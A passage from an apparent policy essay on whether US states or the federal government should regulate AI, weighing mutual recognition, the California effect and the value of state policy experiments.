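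Under mutual recognition, each state accepts products that meet the rules of the state they come from. The European Court of Justice applied this idea in 1979, when it ruled that Germany couldn't keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur merely because it contained less alcohol than German law required, since drinkers could read the label and decide for themselves. Mutual recognition is sensible when different rules protect people about equally well, or when only buyers take the risk.

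Recognizing the law of a developer's home state works less well when states disagree about how much protection people need. In the example, state C would have to accept reports after 15 days because state A does, and developers would have a reason to move to the laxest state. A model that helps someone attack a power station can also hurt people who never chose to use it. Since many leading AI companies are based in California, this approach would make California's rules close to national ones, whether or not they were the best.

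Sometimes companies solve the problem by following the strictest rule everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called a version of this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Companies are most likely to do this when making separate versions of a product costs more than making one strict version. A developer trains a model once, so it can hardly secure the training run to one standard for New York and another for Texas. Turning off a chatbot feature in one state is much easier, and Schruers warns that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

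If developers would follow the strictest rule anyway, the patchwork costs them less than one might expect from the number of laws. They would need one main compliance system, plus some extra forms. Replacing the state laws with a laxer national one would then save them money mostly by lowering the standard. But following the strictest rule doesn't work when laws truly conflict, such as when one requires developers to check someone's age and another forbids collecting the information needed to do it. It also means that one state's legislators set the rule for people who can't vote for them, which should trouble those who think every state should make its own choice, too.

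### What states can learn from each other

Fiefia defends state laws by calling the states "laboratories of democracy". The idea comes from another of Justice Brandeis's dissents, *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), in which he wrote that one state could try a new policy "without risk to the rest of the country".

That condition often fails for AI. If a state experiments with no safety rules, a dangerous model trained there could harm people anywhere. An experiment with stricter rules mostly risks higher costs and slower releases, though these can also spread to other states. This is a reason to prefer a federal minimum, which lets states experiment with stricter rules but not with having none. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states.

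States are also unlikely to learn from experience which rules prevent catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, two states could follow different rules for a decade and probably see no difference. They could learn whether reports filed within 72 hours contain enough information to be useful, or whether outside auditors find problems that companies missed, but only if companies behave differently in different states. If every developer sends all its reports within 72 hours to satisfy New York, nobody will find out how well California's 15-day deadline would have worked.

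The value of an experiment depends partly on how long its results stay useful. Suppose one of two possible rules is worth 3 a year more than the other, but nobody knows which. Congress could pick one now, with an even chance of being right. Or it could let half the states try each rule for two years, losing 2 a year from the divergence, and then adopt the better one nationally. Apart from that loss, the average benefits during those two years would be the same, since half the country would have the better rule. If the better rule then stays useful for five years, the experiment gains 0.5 × 3 × 5 = 7.5 and loses 4, so it is worthwhile. If both rules become obsolete after two more years, it gains only 3, which is less than the 4 it loses.

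Fiefia objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He is right that a state might urgently need a new rule during that time. But if AI changes that quickly, what states learn from their experiments will go out of date quickly too.
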